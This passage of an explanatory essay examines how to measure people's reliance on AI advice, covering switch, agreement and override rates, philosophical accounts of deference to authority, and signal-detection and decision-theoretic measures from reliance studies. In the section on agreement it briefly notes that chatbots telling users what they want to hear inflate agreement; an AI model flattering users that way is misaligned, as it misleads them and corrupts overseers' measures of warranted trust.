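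In one analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared three groups of nine participants. One group saw only the model's prediction, one saw the prediction and the model's confidence score, and one saw the prediction and an explanation. Participants who saw the confidence score switched significantly more often than those in the other two groups. Agreement rates followed a similar but weaker pattern, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.54), but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of the score on agreement.

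The two measures differ partly because the agreement rate also counts cases where the judge would have matched the advice unaided. If judges do so in 60% of cases, raising the switch rate from 30% to 50% raises the agreement rate only from 72% to 80%. The switch rate is more sensitive, but it rests on fewer cases, just three for the grants officer. Those cases also tend to be harder, so her switch rate is weak evidence of how she would treat advice on a routine application.

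Earlier advice can influence initial judgments. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants repeatedly diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing a computer's diagnosis. One version of the system had learned from data with too many dengue cases. Because repeated advice could shift participants' initial diagnoses in later trials, the researchers included the trial number in their analysis. A participant who learns to expect "dengue" and gives it as her initial diagnosis will disagree with the system less often and have fewer chances to switch, although the system has influenced her more.

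### What an office loses without an initial judgment

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a judgment before the advice, but most workplaces don't record one. If the grants office stores only the advice and the final decision, cases 1 and 8 both appear as "yes" followed by "yes". The office can still calculate an agreement rate of 80% and an override rate of 20%, but it can't tell that the advice changed one decision and left seven as they were.

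*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) calls this the main problem with measuring reliance from a single decision made with AI support. Sometimes there is no earlier judgment to record. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, points out that people may use an AI system as their main source of information or to explore a subject, without ever forming an initial decision.

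An office could ask staff to write down an answer before they see the advice, but that adds work and may change how they think about each case. Other designs compare groups of decisions instead.

To create a **control group without advice**, the office runs the system on a random sample of cases and hides its recommendation on half of them. Suppose final decisions match the hidden recommendations 74% of the time and the visible ones 88%. Showing the advice then raised agreement by 14 percentage points. If nobody moved away from the advice, staff switched to it in about 14 / 26 = 54% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. If some did move away from it, the 14 points are the net effect of switches in both directions.

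If the same employee handles cases with and without advice, she may learn the system's habits and apply them to the control cases, where its recommendation is hidden. This makes the effect of advice look smaller. Assigning each team to a single condition reduces this problem, but then differences between the teams can distort the result, especially if there are few teams.

**Staggered introduction.** An organisation may introduce a system in one office before another. Suppose decisions in the first office match the system's recommendations 72% of the time before staff can see the recommendations and 85% afterwards. In the second office, where staff still cannot see them, the rate rises from 73% to 76% over the same period. The estimated effect of showing the recommendations is 13 − 3 = 10 percentage points. This is an average for the first office, and it is valid only if both rates would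 otherwise have changed by the same amount. Managers may give the system first to the office that is keenest to use it, so a random order is better.

Running a new system on old cases can overstate the starting rate if developers trained the system on those same decisions, because it may match them better than it would match new ones. The system's influence will then look too small.

**Randomly varied advice.** For applications that could reasonably go either way, the office could randomly choose whether the system recommends approval or refusal. If staff approve 60% of those applications after a recommendation to approve and 35% after one to refuse, the recommendation determines the outcome in at least 25% of them. This measures influence without asking staff for an initial judgment, but only on borderline applications. Laboratory researchers can give deliberately bad recommendations on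 clear cases, but an office could hardly do that when its decisions affect real people.

### Influence that a switch rate misses

Like the weight of advice, a switch rate doesn't capture changes in confidence. Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time and the judge treats his errors as independent of her own. His advice then multiplies the odds on the answer he gives by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, whether or not she switches.

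If a judge is 70% sure that the answer is "no", and an adviser's "yes" divides her odds on "no" by four, her confidence in "no" falls to 37% and she switches. If she starts out 90% sure, the same advice lowers her confidence to 69%, and she keeps her answer. Judges who are more confident in their first answers will switch less often even when they treat the advice as equally strong evidence, so a difference in switch rates between two tasks may reflect only how hard the tasks are.

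Advice that supports the judge's answer also has an effect. If she is 70% sure of "no" and the advisor also says "no", she should become about 90% sure. For a doctor deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, that change could decide whether she orders another scan or sends the patient home. The switch rate excludes this case because the judge and advisor agreed from the start, and the agreement rate counts it as a match whether or not the advice had any effect. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest also recording people's confidence as a sign of reliance, since it can rise for bad reasons as well as good ones.

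### What an override rate depends on

An override rate depends on which cases people review, so an organisation can change the rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose an office has 800 clear cases and 200 doubtful ones, and its staff would override the system on 2% of the clear cases and 20% of the doubtful ones. If they review everything, they override it 16 + 40 = 56 times in 1,000 cases, a rate of 5.6%. If the system settles the clear cases automatically, they override it 40 times in 200, a rate of 20%. If the office divides those 40 overrides by all 1,000 cases instead, it reports 4%.

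Experimenters choose their cases too. Zhang and colleagues used a model that was right on 84% of a representative test set. They wanted to study how people respond to uncertain predictions, so they drew equal numbers of cases from each level of the model's confidence, which lowered its accuracy in the experiment to 75%. People may override a model more often on such a sample than they would in ordinary use.

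Overriding also takes time. Casolin and colleagues describe a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. Five studies supported it, and people engaged more with the AI's explanations when they could earn more by performing well. The theory is about the effort of checking, but paperwork can similarly discourage people from overriding an answer they have already checked.

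Suppose an employee considers a correct decision worth an hour of her time, and overriding advice requires a 20-minute form. If she thinks the advice is wrong with probability p, overriding it raises the chance of a correct decision by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The form is worth filling in only if (2p − 1) × 60 is more than 20, so p must be above 67%. With no form, she would override whenever p was above 50%. With a 40-minute form, she would need to be more than 83% sure.

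A longer form can therefore lower the override rate while employees' opinions of the advice stay the same. An employee who is 60% sure that the system is wrong will accept its recommendation and be recorded as agreeing. If accepting a recommendation required an equally long form, the effort would be the same either way, and employees would override whenever they were more than 50% sure that the system was wrong. A manager who compares override rates between offices needs to know what staff in each office have to do when they disagree, as well as which cases they see.

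### Agreement has no direction

Swapping the advice and final-decision columns in the table of ten cases leaves the agreement rate at 80%. The rate counts matches, so it does not show whether the judge followed the advisor or the advisor imitated the judge.

Suppose the office regularly retrains its system on the grants officer's past decisions. The system learns to recommend refusing applications like case 9 and approving ones like case 10, as she does. Her override rate falls from 20% toward zero, though she decides exactly as before. A supervisor might wrongly conclude that she has come to trust the system or stopped checking it. Randomly varying the recommendation on borderline applications would help to reveal the mistake, because her decisions would not change with it. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear can produce high agreement in a similar way.

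An advisor that repeats the judge's opinion can also gain influence over her later decisions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online participants to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. A pilot study had identified questions that most people answer confidently and in the same way, including some that they get wrong. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant a model that matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 questions, then measured how willing participants were to follow the model on ten more.

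Participants with no information about the model's accuracy relied on it more if it had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 questions before continuing, and that accuracy then affected their reliance much more than past agreement did. Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own biases may rely too much on models that share them and too little on models that could correct them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

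## Why does a high agreement rate not show whether deference was warranted?

Even if an office knew exactly how often a system's advice changed its staff's decisions, it would not know whether they had good reason to follow it. Suppose three reviewers each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a system that is right in 95 of them. Reviewer A overrides the system on exactly the five cases it got wrong. Reviewer B also overrides it five times, but picks the cases at random. Reviewer C never overrides it.

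| Reviewer | Overrides | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The system's five errors | 95% | 100% |
| B | Five cases at random | 95% | 90.5% on average |
| C | None | 100% | 95% |

In a yes-or-no case, an override corrects the recommendation if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. Each of B's overrides has a 5% chance of correcting an error, so on average B corrects 0.25 errors and introduces 4.75, for 95 + 0.25 − 4.75 = 90.5 correct decisions. About three times in four, B would correct none of the five errors and get 90 decisions right.

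A and B have the same agreement rate, yet A is right almost ten percentage points more often. C agrees most and is more accurate than B but less accurate than A. A manager worried about rubber-stamping would probably question C first, although B is wrong more often. Overriding improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases she overrides, and the override rate doesn't show whether she is.

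Anyone who has the correct answers can distinguish A from B by measuring discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, but the answers don't help to distinguish two people who both behave like C.

### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose two people, Clara and Colin, both accept a system's recommendations. Before she started, Clara checked the system on 200 old cases whose right answers had since become known. It had been right in 190 of them. On her own she got 160 right, and she could not find any pattern in the system's ten mistakes. She decided to accept its recommendations and spend her time on other work. Colin accepts them because that is the quickest way to get through his cases.

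After 100 cases, both have an agreement rate of 100%, an accuracy of 95% and the same five errors. Timing each decision wouldn't tell them apart either, because Clara did her thinking beforehand and now clicks as fast as he does.

They differ first in their evidence. Clara has evidence of both the system's accuracy and her own, and she needs both to know that following the system is better than judging for herself. She also needs enough cases. The system was right in 190 of 200, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 91% to 98%, well above her own 80%. If she had checked only 20 cases and found 19 right, the interval would run from about 75% to nearly 100%, and the system might have been no better than she was. The old cases must also resemble the new ones.

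Clara hardly looks at individual cases, but she looks up the outcomes of 20 closed cases every month. Colin looks at neither the cases nor the outcomes.

This affects what each would do if the system got worse. If an update lowered its accuracy to 70%, Clara would expect to find about six errors in a month's sample instead of one. If she stops following the system when she finds four or more, she has an 89% chance of stopping after the first sample, and less than a 2% chance of stopping in a month when nothing has changed. She would then use her own judgment and be right 80% of the time, while Colin would still be following the system and be right 70% of the time. Records from before the update can't show this difference, because it appears only afterwards.

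Clara's deference is therefore warranted, while Colin's is abdication. Other people fall between them. Someone who studied the system's record three years ago and never looked again started out like Clara, but their grounds for deferring weaken with every update to the system. Someone who has never seen the record but would refuse an absurd recommendation is a little better than Colin.

### What would make following the advice right?

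The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction for governments, between *de facto* and normative authority. A state has *de facto* authority when people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule, and normative authority only if they are correct. An agreement rate is at most evidence of obedience. It doesn't establish even *de facto* authority, since Colin obeys without any view about whether the system deserves obedience.

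The best-known test of legitimate authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who returned to it in *The Problem of Authority*. The test's central part is the *normal justification thesis*, that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following it than by following her own judgment. Raz also held that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, and that she must be able to know that the authority passes the test. Placani criticises this last condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

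If accuracy matters most in these cases, the system passes Raz's test for both reviewers. Each does better by following it, and Colin could have found this out because he had the same access to the record as Clara. The test can therefore show that the advice deserves to be followed without showing that Colin follows it for that reason.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted Raz's theory to belief, in a version that Lackey (2018) describes and argues against in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. For Zagzebski, deferring is justified when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Clara has made that judgment and Colin hasn't, so this version does distinguish them. Once someone has judged this, the authority's view should *preempt* her other reasons, which means that it replaces them. She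 still remembers them but gives them no weight, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the risk of a fine. On this view, good judgment produces an agreement rate of 100%.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. If the system is right in 95% of cases, Clara is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, they would typically disagree on 23 cases in 100. The system would be right in 19 of those and Clara in four. If she always follows the system, she gets 95 right. If she only gives its answer extra weight, and keeps her own in a random third of the disagreements, she gets about 90. Raz concluded that someone in Clara's position reaches the authority's level only by letting its judgment replace her own completely.

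Zagzebski supports this with experiments on rats and people. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Reviewer B makes the same mistake by overriding 5% of the recommendations of a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

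### Objections to always following

Lackey replies that other rules beat both the rats and the people, such as following the authority except when one knows, or is certain, that it is wrong. If Clara were certain in only two disagreements, both among the four where she is right, this rule would give her 97 correct decisions and an agreement rate of 98%. Lackey's claim holds for the knowledge rule, because nobody can know something false. Certainty can be mistaken, so the certainty rule helps only if Clara is right more often than wrong when she feels certain that the system is wrong. If the system is independent and right 95% of the time, she should override it only if she was more than 95% sure before she saw its answer.

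Lackey's second objection concerns absurd advice. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, Zagzebski says that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his own belief about the pills more. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by weighing it against everything else he knows, which preemption rules out. She also warns that someone who has set aside her own evidence for years may have little to fall back on when she stops trusting the authority. This is a problem for Clara, who plans to return to her own judgment if the system starts failing. If she has stopped reading files, she may no longer be right 80% of the time.

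Lackey proposes treating experts as advisors, whose testimony is always one piece of evidence among others, as it is for a jury. Someone who does this could still agree with the expert 100% of the time. Lackey points out that a person could reach the same answers as a preempter, who lets the authority's word replace their own reasons, by treating that word as strong enough to outweigh everything else each time. A reviewer who preempts and one who weighs can therefore leave identical records even though they reason differently.

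A similar difficulty arises when the reviewer already agrees with the advice. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption gives especially bad results in these cases. If Clara has read an application carefully and found three good reasons to approve it, replacing them with "the system says yes" leaves her with the same answer and a poorer grasp of why it is right. The office would count a match either way, and would notice the loss only when the applicant's rival demanded an explanation. Lackey gives a parallel example of an oncologist who tells a patient, solely on a colleague's word, that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct and the colleague is reliable, but the oncologist can't answer questions about it.

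Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises the further problem of experts who exploit the people who defer to them. Hexsel responds by defending a narrower version of preemption, on which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases, and argues that accepting it need not leave them open to such exploitation.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI and sides with Lackey, but the rule he arrives at is close to deference by default. Users should follow a system that has proved itself unless one of four things is true:

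- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Clara's monthly sample covers the second condition, and someone could check the first and third without reading every file. The fourth is harder to check. If the decisive letter is on page nine of an application and the system never processed it, only a person who reads page nine will find out. Reading 100 files at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours and can catch at most five errors, or one every 200 minutes. That is probably worth it if an error would make a family lose its home, and probably not if it would delay a library card. How much attention warranted deference requires therefore depends on the stakes, which an agreement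 rate doesn't measure.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's list of checks that need no expertise in the subject: a layperson can notice that other authorities disagree, that the supposed authority has made a logical mistake, or that its claim implies something false in another field. Jäger also treats authority as temporary, because the authority can lose its competence or the layperson can catch up. Lange thinks few current AI systems easily meet his requirements, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

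### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Clara followed the system on five cases where it was wrong. Whether those were mistakes depends on how one grades reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards that researchers often conflate. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if she accepts advice whenever she can expect the advisor to do better than she would. Clara relied inappropriately five times by the outcome standard and never by the strategy standard.

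Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard. They imagine two loan applications with identical details. An AI advises that both borrowers are unlikely to default, but one repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the loan officer was right to follow the advice for the first borrower and wrong to follow it for the second, although she had no way to tell them apart.

For yes-or-no decisions, the outcome standard gives the same score as accuracy, because accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice both produce the right answer. A scores 100% on both measures, C scores 95% and B averages 90.5%. With more options, the two can differ, because someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose a wrong answer. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. They can tell from its explanations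 when it is right, so they take its answer in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves. Both rely on it almost perfectly, but Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

The strategy standard does not specify what information the expectation should rest on. Clara uses only the system's past performance. Fok and Weld note that under such a policy, person and machine together can never do better than the better of the two alone, so her accuracy stays at 95%. She could do better if she knew, for instance, that the system's 60 recommendations of "yes" were all correct and its 40 recommendations of "no" included all five errors. She could then accept every "yes" and read only the other 40 files. If she corrected three of the errors and overrode no correct recommendations, she would be right in 98 cases and agree with the system in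 97.

Colin is a problem for both standards. An observer who knows that the system is right 95% of the time and Colin 80% will judge that he was right to accept every recommendation. To distinguish him from Clara, the observer has to find out what each of them knew and grade them on what they had reason to expect. The strategy standard removes luck from the grade, but someone who had no strategy can still get a good grade under it.

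Raees and Papangelis are stricter. They write that people who follow all the recommendations of a highly accurate system may perform well but are "merely complying", so their reliance is not appropriate. That description fits Colin but seems too harsh on Clara, who can't tell which recommendations are wrong and would lose accuracy by guessing. Their definition, however, requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. An office that employs her to catch errors has reason to be dissatisfied, even though it can't fault her judgment.

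### Decisions without a correct answer

All of this assumes that the system is either right or wrong. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from the psychology of groups between *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and *judgmental* tasks, which depend on values or taste. If a council has money for either a youth club or a hospice, nobody can later look up which choice was correct. Without a correct answer, there is no accuracy rate like the 95%, nobody can score the reviewers, and Clara can't study the kind of record she relied on.

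Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, argues that people have no uncontroversial way to check whether a supposed moral expert gets moral questions right. Deference on such questions can still be reasonable. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that he is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. He might do well to take her word, since his own reasoning could carry the same bias. But he can only have learned that she is good at it from cases where he eventually saw that she was right, so his evidence is thinner than Clara's 200 outcomes.

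Raz's condition about deciding for oneself also matters more here. Even if an advisor could choose a better career for a person than she would, many people would think she should make the choice herself. A public official is in a different position, because the council may have adopted criteria for its grants. Whether a recommendation follows those criteria is partly a factual question that someone can check, unlike whether the criteria are good.

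People who agree on a decision may disagree about the reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested how much this matters to people choosing an AI advisor. Its 121 online participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, filled in a standard 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

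Each participant saw replies from three advisors, which the researchers matched to the questionnaire scores. For someone who cared more about kindness than achievement, the replies were:

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens one's reputation | 29% |
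| Matches reason only | Stay home | Caring also means not overextending oneself | 40% |

The last column gives the share of participants' choices, across all eight dilemmas, that went to each advisor when they were asked which one they would want to consult about a similar decision. The share for the advisor that gave their reasons but recommended the other option was 8.3 percentage points higher than for the advisor that matched both their reasons and their decision (95% interval 2.7 to 13.7), and 10.1 points higher than for the one that matched only their decision (3.9 to 16.2).

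The first two advisors would be equally good matches by agreement rate, even though one of them argues from a value that the participant ranks lower. That advisor recommends the party for the sake of reputation, so it may recommend staying home in a later case where the friend knows nobody important.

The preference did not last when participants considered new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would say. The gap between the full match and the advisor that matched only the reason shifted 12.9 points in favor of the full match, and no advisor was reliably ahead. Participants also became less willing to use any of the advisors as the advisor's role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message, and 38% about whom to let act for them. Consulting and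 acting give the cleanest comparison because both used the same six tasks.

The choices of advisor were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether anyone accepted the advice. The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which decision each participant's values favoured. Some participants may have wanted to stay home, so the advisor that seemed to disagree with them actually agreed. The study is therefore weak evidence that people seek out disagreement. It is better evidence that wanting an advisor's view differs from letting it decide, because more than three times as many choices rejected all advisors when the advisor would act as when it would only be consulted.

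### What the rates are good for

The best defence of agreement and override rates is that an office already has the data for them, and it can't interview every reviewer about every decision. On this view, a rate is a warning sign like a high temperature, which justifies an examination but doesn't identify the illness.

If the office also knows how accurate the system is, it can learn a good deal from an extreme rate. In the 100 cases with five errors, the number of overrides limits how accurate the reviewer can be.

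| Overrides | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 85% | 95% |
| 30 | 65% | 75% |

A reviewer who makes 30 overrides has rejected at least 25 correct recommendations, whatever her reasons. A reviewer who makes none has caught no errors. If the office has a reviewer in order to catch errors, zero overrides shows that the arrangement isn't working, even if the reviewer is Clara. Fok and Weld similarly suggest that when a system far outperforms its users, it may be naive to regard the human as providing meaningful oversight. But the table is least informative at five overrides, where the rate looks most reassuring because it matches the system's error rate.

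The defence also needs a sensible benchmark for "extreme". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following advice that differs from one's own judgment more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. If nothing in the files reveals the system's errors, that person would always follow it, and Clara's rate is right. If the files reveal all five errors, she follows it too often. The paper also recommends measuring the loss in accuracy or money instead of the distance from the ideal rate. When advisor and judge are equally good and nothing indicates which is right in a given case, any rate does equally well, so even a large departure from the benchmark causes no loss.

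In a small sample, a 100% agreement rate can be a false alarm. A reviewer as good as A, who catches every error, will agree with the system on every case in 36% of batches of 20, because the system makes no mistakes in those batches. Over 1,000 cases, the system would make about 50 errors, so a 100% agreement rate would be a real reason to investigate.

A change in the rate is also worth investigating, but its direction is easy to misread. If the system's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, A's agreement rate falls to 70% while her accuracy stays at 100%, and Colin, who still agrees every time, becomes only 70% accurate. A manager who treated the drop in agreement as a staff problem would call in A. A steady rate isn't reassuring either, since a reviewer who slid from A's behaviour into B's would keep an agreement rate of 95% throughout.

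The warning becomes unreliable once reviewers adjust their agreement rates to avoid it. If the office tells reviewers it expects them to override about 5% of recommendations, Colin can comply by rejecting every twentieth one. His agreement rate would then look as healthy as A's, but his expected accuracy would fall from 95% to 90.5%.

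## Which measures separate discerning from indiscriminate reliance?

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who rejects every twentieth recommendation has the same override rate as one who rejects exactly the wrong ones. Researchers who know the right answers can use several measures to tell the two reviewers apart. Some of these measures also require the answer each reviewer gave before seeing the advice.

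### Eight ways a decision can go

In a yes-or-no task, the initial judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways researchers label them. The table below applies the labels to an invented judge who decides 100 cases. She gets 80 right on her own, the advice is right in 90, and their errors are independent. The advice contradicts her in 26 cases, and she switches in 8 of them, 6 times to the right answer and 2 times to the wrong one.

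| Initial | Advice | Final | Cases | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 72 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
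| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

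The traditional measures ignore the initial judgment:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

This judge follows 4 of 10 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance rate is 40%. She rejects 12 of 90 right ones, so her under-reliance rate is 13%. But in two of the four cases counted as over-reliance, she had already chosen the wrong answer. Without the advice, she would have matched 2 of the 10 wrong recommendations and departed from 18 of the 90 right ones, and both rates would have been 20%.

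Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the judge's first answer. They use two measures:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

The first measure is how often a judge who started out wrong adopted the advice when it was right. The second is how often a judge who started out right resisted the advice when it was wrong. The judge in the table scores 6/18, or 33%, on the first and 6/8, or 75%, on the second. Scoring high on both requires telling good advice from bad, because someone who always follows the advice scores 100% and 0%, and someone who never follows it scores 0% and 100%.

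Cabitza and colleagues (2023) ask whether a technology *dominates* the people who use it, and whether its influence helps or harms them. They label all eight combinations and sort them by the final result. Here the advice corrected six decisions (beneficial over-reliance) and turned two right decisions wrong (detrimental over-reliance), which raised the judge's right answers from 80 to 84. These names can confuse readers who know the traditional labels, under which a judge who drops a wrong answer for right advice shows "appropriate reliance", not "beneficial over-reliance". They also use "weight of advice" for a measure of whether people change their decisions, not for the fraction that psychologists calculate from numerical estimates.

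Eight combinations are too few when there are more than two possible answers. For a patient with a cold, a judge may diagnose influenza and a system may diagnose dengue. They disagree and are both wrong, a case that neither relative measure covers.

### Telling good advice from bad, and being ready to take it

A judge who becomes more willing to take any advice will raise her relative AI reliance and lower her relative self-reliance, while one who becomes better at spotting errors can raise both. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, gives separate measures of willingness to take advice and ability to spot errors.

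The theory assumes that each piece of contradicting advice strikes the judge as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some wrong advice looks better than some right advice. The judge accepts whatever passes her threshold. Her ability to tell the two kinds apart, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Her *response bias*, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The analyst calculates both from two rates:

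d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of right advice that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice she accepts. When she initially disagrees with the advice, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The judge is reluctant to take advice if c is positive and takes it readily if c is negative.

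A reviewer who rejects every twentieth recommendation accepts, on average, 95% of both the right and the wrong ones, so d′ is 0. A reviewer who rejects all the errors and nothing else has an infinite d′. For someone who accepts everything, the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. Since z(100%) is infinite, d′, the difference between the two z-scores, is undefined. Signal detection therefore can't show whether a person who always agrees could have recognised an error.

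### What people did in ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* applies this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists judging skin lesions, specialists diagnosing growths in colonoscopy videos, and lay people judging deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. They correctly contradicted people's own answers in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%.

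People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The paper calculates d′ separately for each dataset, but putting the two pooled rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. With that d′, a judge shown one right and one wrong piece of contradicting advice would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The positive c means people mostly kept their first answer.

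The same averages imply a final agreement rate of about 76%, because people and the AI agreed from the start in 66% of cases and people switched to the AI's answer in another 10%. The next table compares this with what would happen if people changed their threshold or became better at spotting errors. Every row is calculated from the paper's rounded averages and assumes that nobody drops an answer the AI supports.

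| How people treat contradicting advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept it | 0% | 0% | 66% | 69.0% |
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 76% | 73.5% |
| Same d′, best threshold | 91% | 82% | 96% | 77.5% |
| Always accept it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.0% |
| d′ of 1.5, best threshold | 86% | 33% | 88% | 82.7% |

People with a d′ of 0.43 could have gained about four percentage points by accepting much more advice. Even with the best threshold, though, they would have beaten blind acceptance by only half a point. Large further gains require a higher d′. The most accurate people in the table would agree with the AI less often than those in the two rows above them.

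In the paper's alternative to advice, a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person, who also sees no advice, breaks the tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. By the same formulas, d′ is about 0.48 and c is about −0.31.

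On the pooled averages, people who broke ties were hardly better at separating right from wrong answers than people who received advice, but they sided with the AI far more often because they had no first answer of their own to defend. Too little use of advice therefore seems to matter more on average than weak discrimination, the other fault that *Beyond AI advice* finds in the advisor arrangement. A positive d′ also need not come from assessing advice, since the tie-breakers never saw any and relied on what they knew about the cases.

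Some of the measured "adoption" may also not be caused by the advice. In the colonoscopy data, specialists diagnosed the same 504 videos twice, at least two weeks apart, first without advice and then with it. Some would have changed their minds anyway, and if people are more likely to revise wrong answers than right ones, repetition alone would produce a positive d′. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers inferred acceptance from the difference between the groups. They set the rate to zero in some cases, such as when everyone in the unadvised group already agreed with the AI. The pooled 34% and 80% are therefore approximate.

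An average also hides different problems. In the hotel-review data, where people had to spot fake reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Taking more advice would have been enough for them to match or beat the alternative. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people had almost no bias for or against its advice. Only a large increase in d′ would have closed the gap, so telling these participants to trust the AI more would not have helped.

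### Splitting the loss in two

Signal detection doesn't show how many errors a person could have caught. Guo and colleagues show this by using as their benchmark a perfectly rational person, who chooses between the human's first answer and the AI's in each case.

Their *reliance level* is the switch rate among initial disagreements. For the judge with 100 cases, it is 8/26, or 31%. Now suppose that details in the files let a careful reader sort her 26 disagreements into two groups. In one group of 16, the system is right 14 times. In the other group of 10, it is right only four times. The framework then needs four scores:

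- The *rational baseline* is what a rational person would score by always following the system or always keeping the human's first answer, whichever is better. Here it is 90 right decisions, from always following.
- The *rational benchmark* is what she would score by using the files too. She would follow the system in the group of 16 and keep the human's answer in the group of 10, for 72 + 14 + 6 = 92.
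- The actual judge scored 84.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is what a rational person would score if she had to switch exactly as often as the actual judge. She would use her eight switches in the group of 16, where she would be right seven times on average. Keeping the human's answer elsewhere would add one right answer from that group and six from the other, for 72 + 7 + 1 + 6 = 86.

The most that case-by-case choice can add is the benchmark minus the baseline, or two decisions here. Guo and colleagues use this difference as their unit:

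reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

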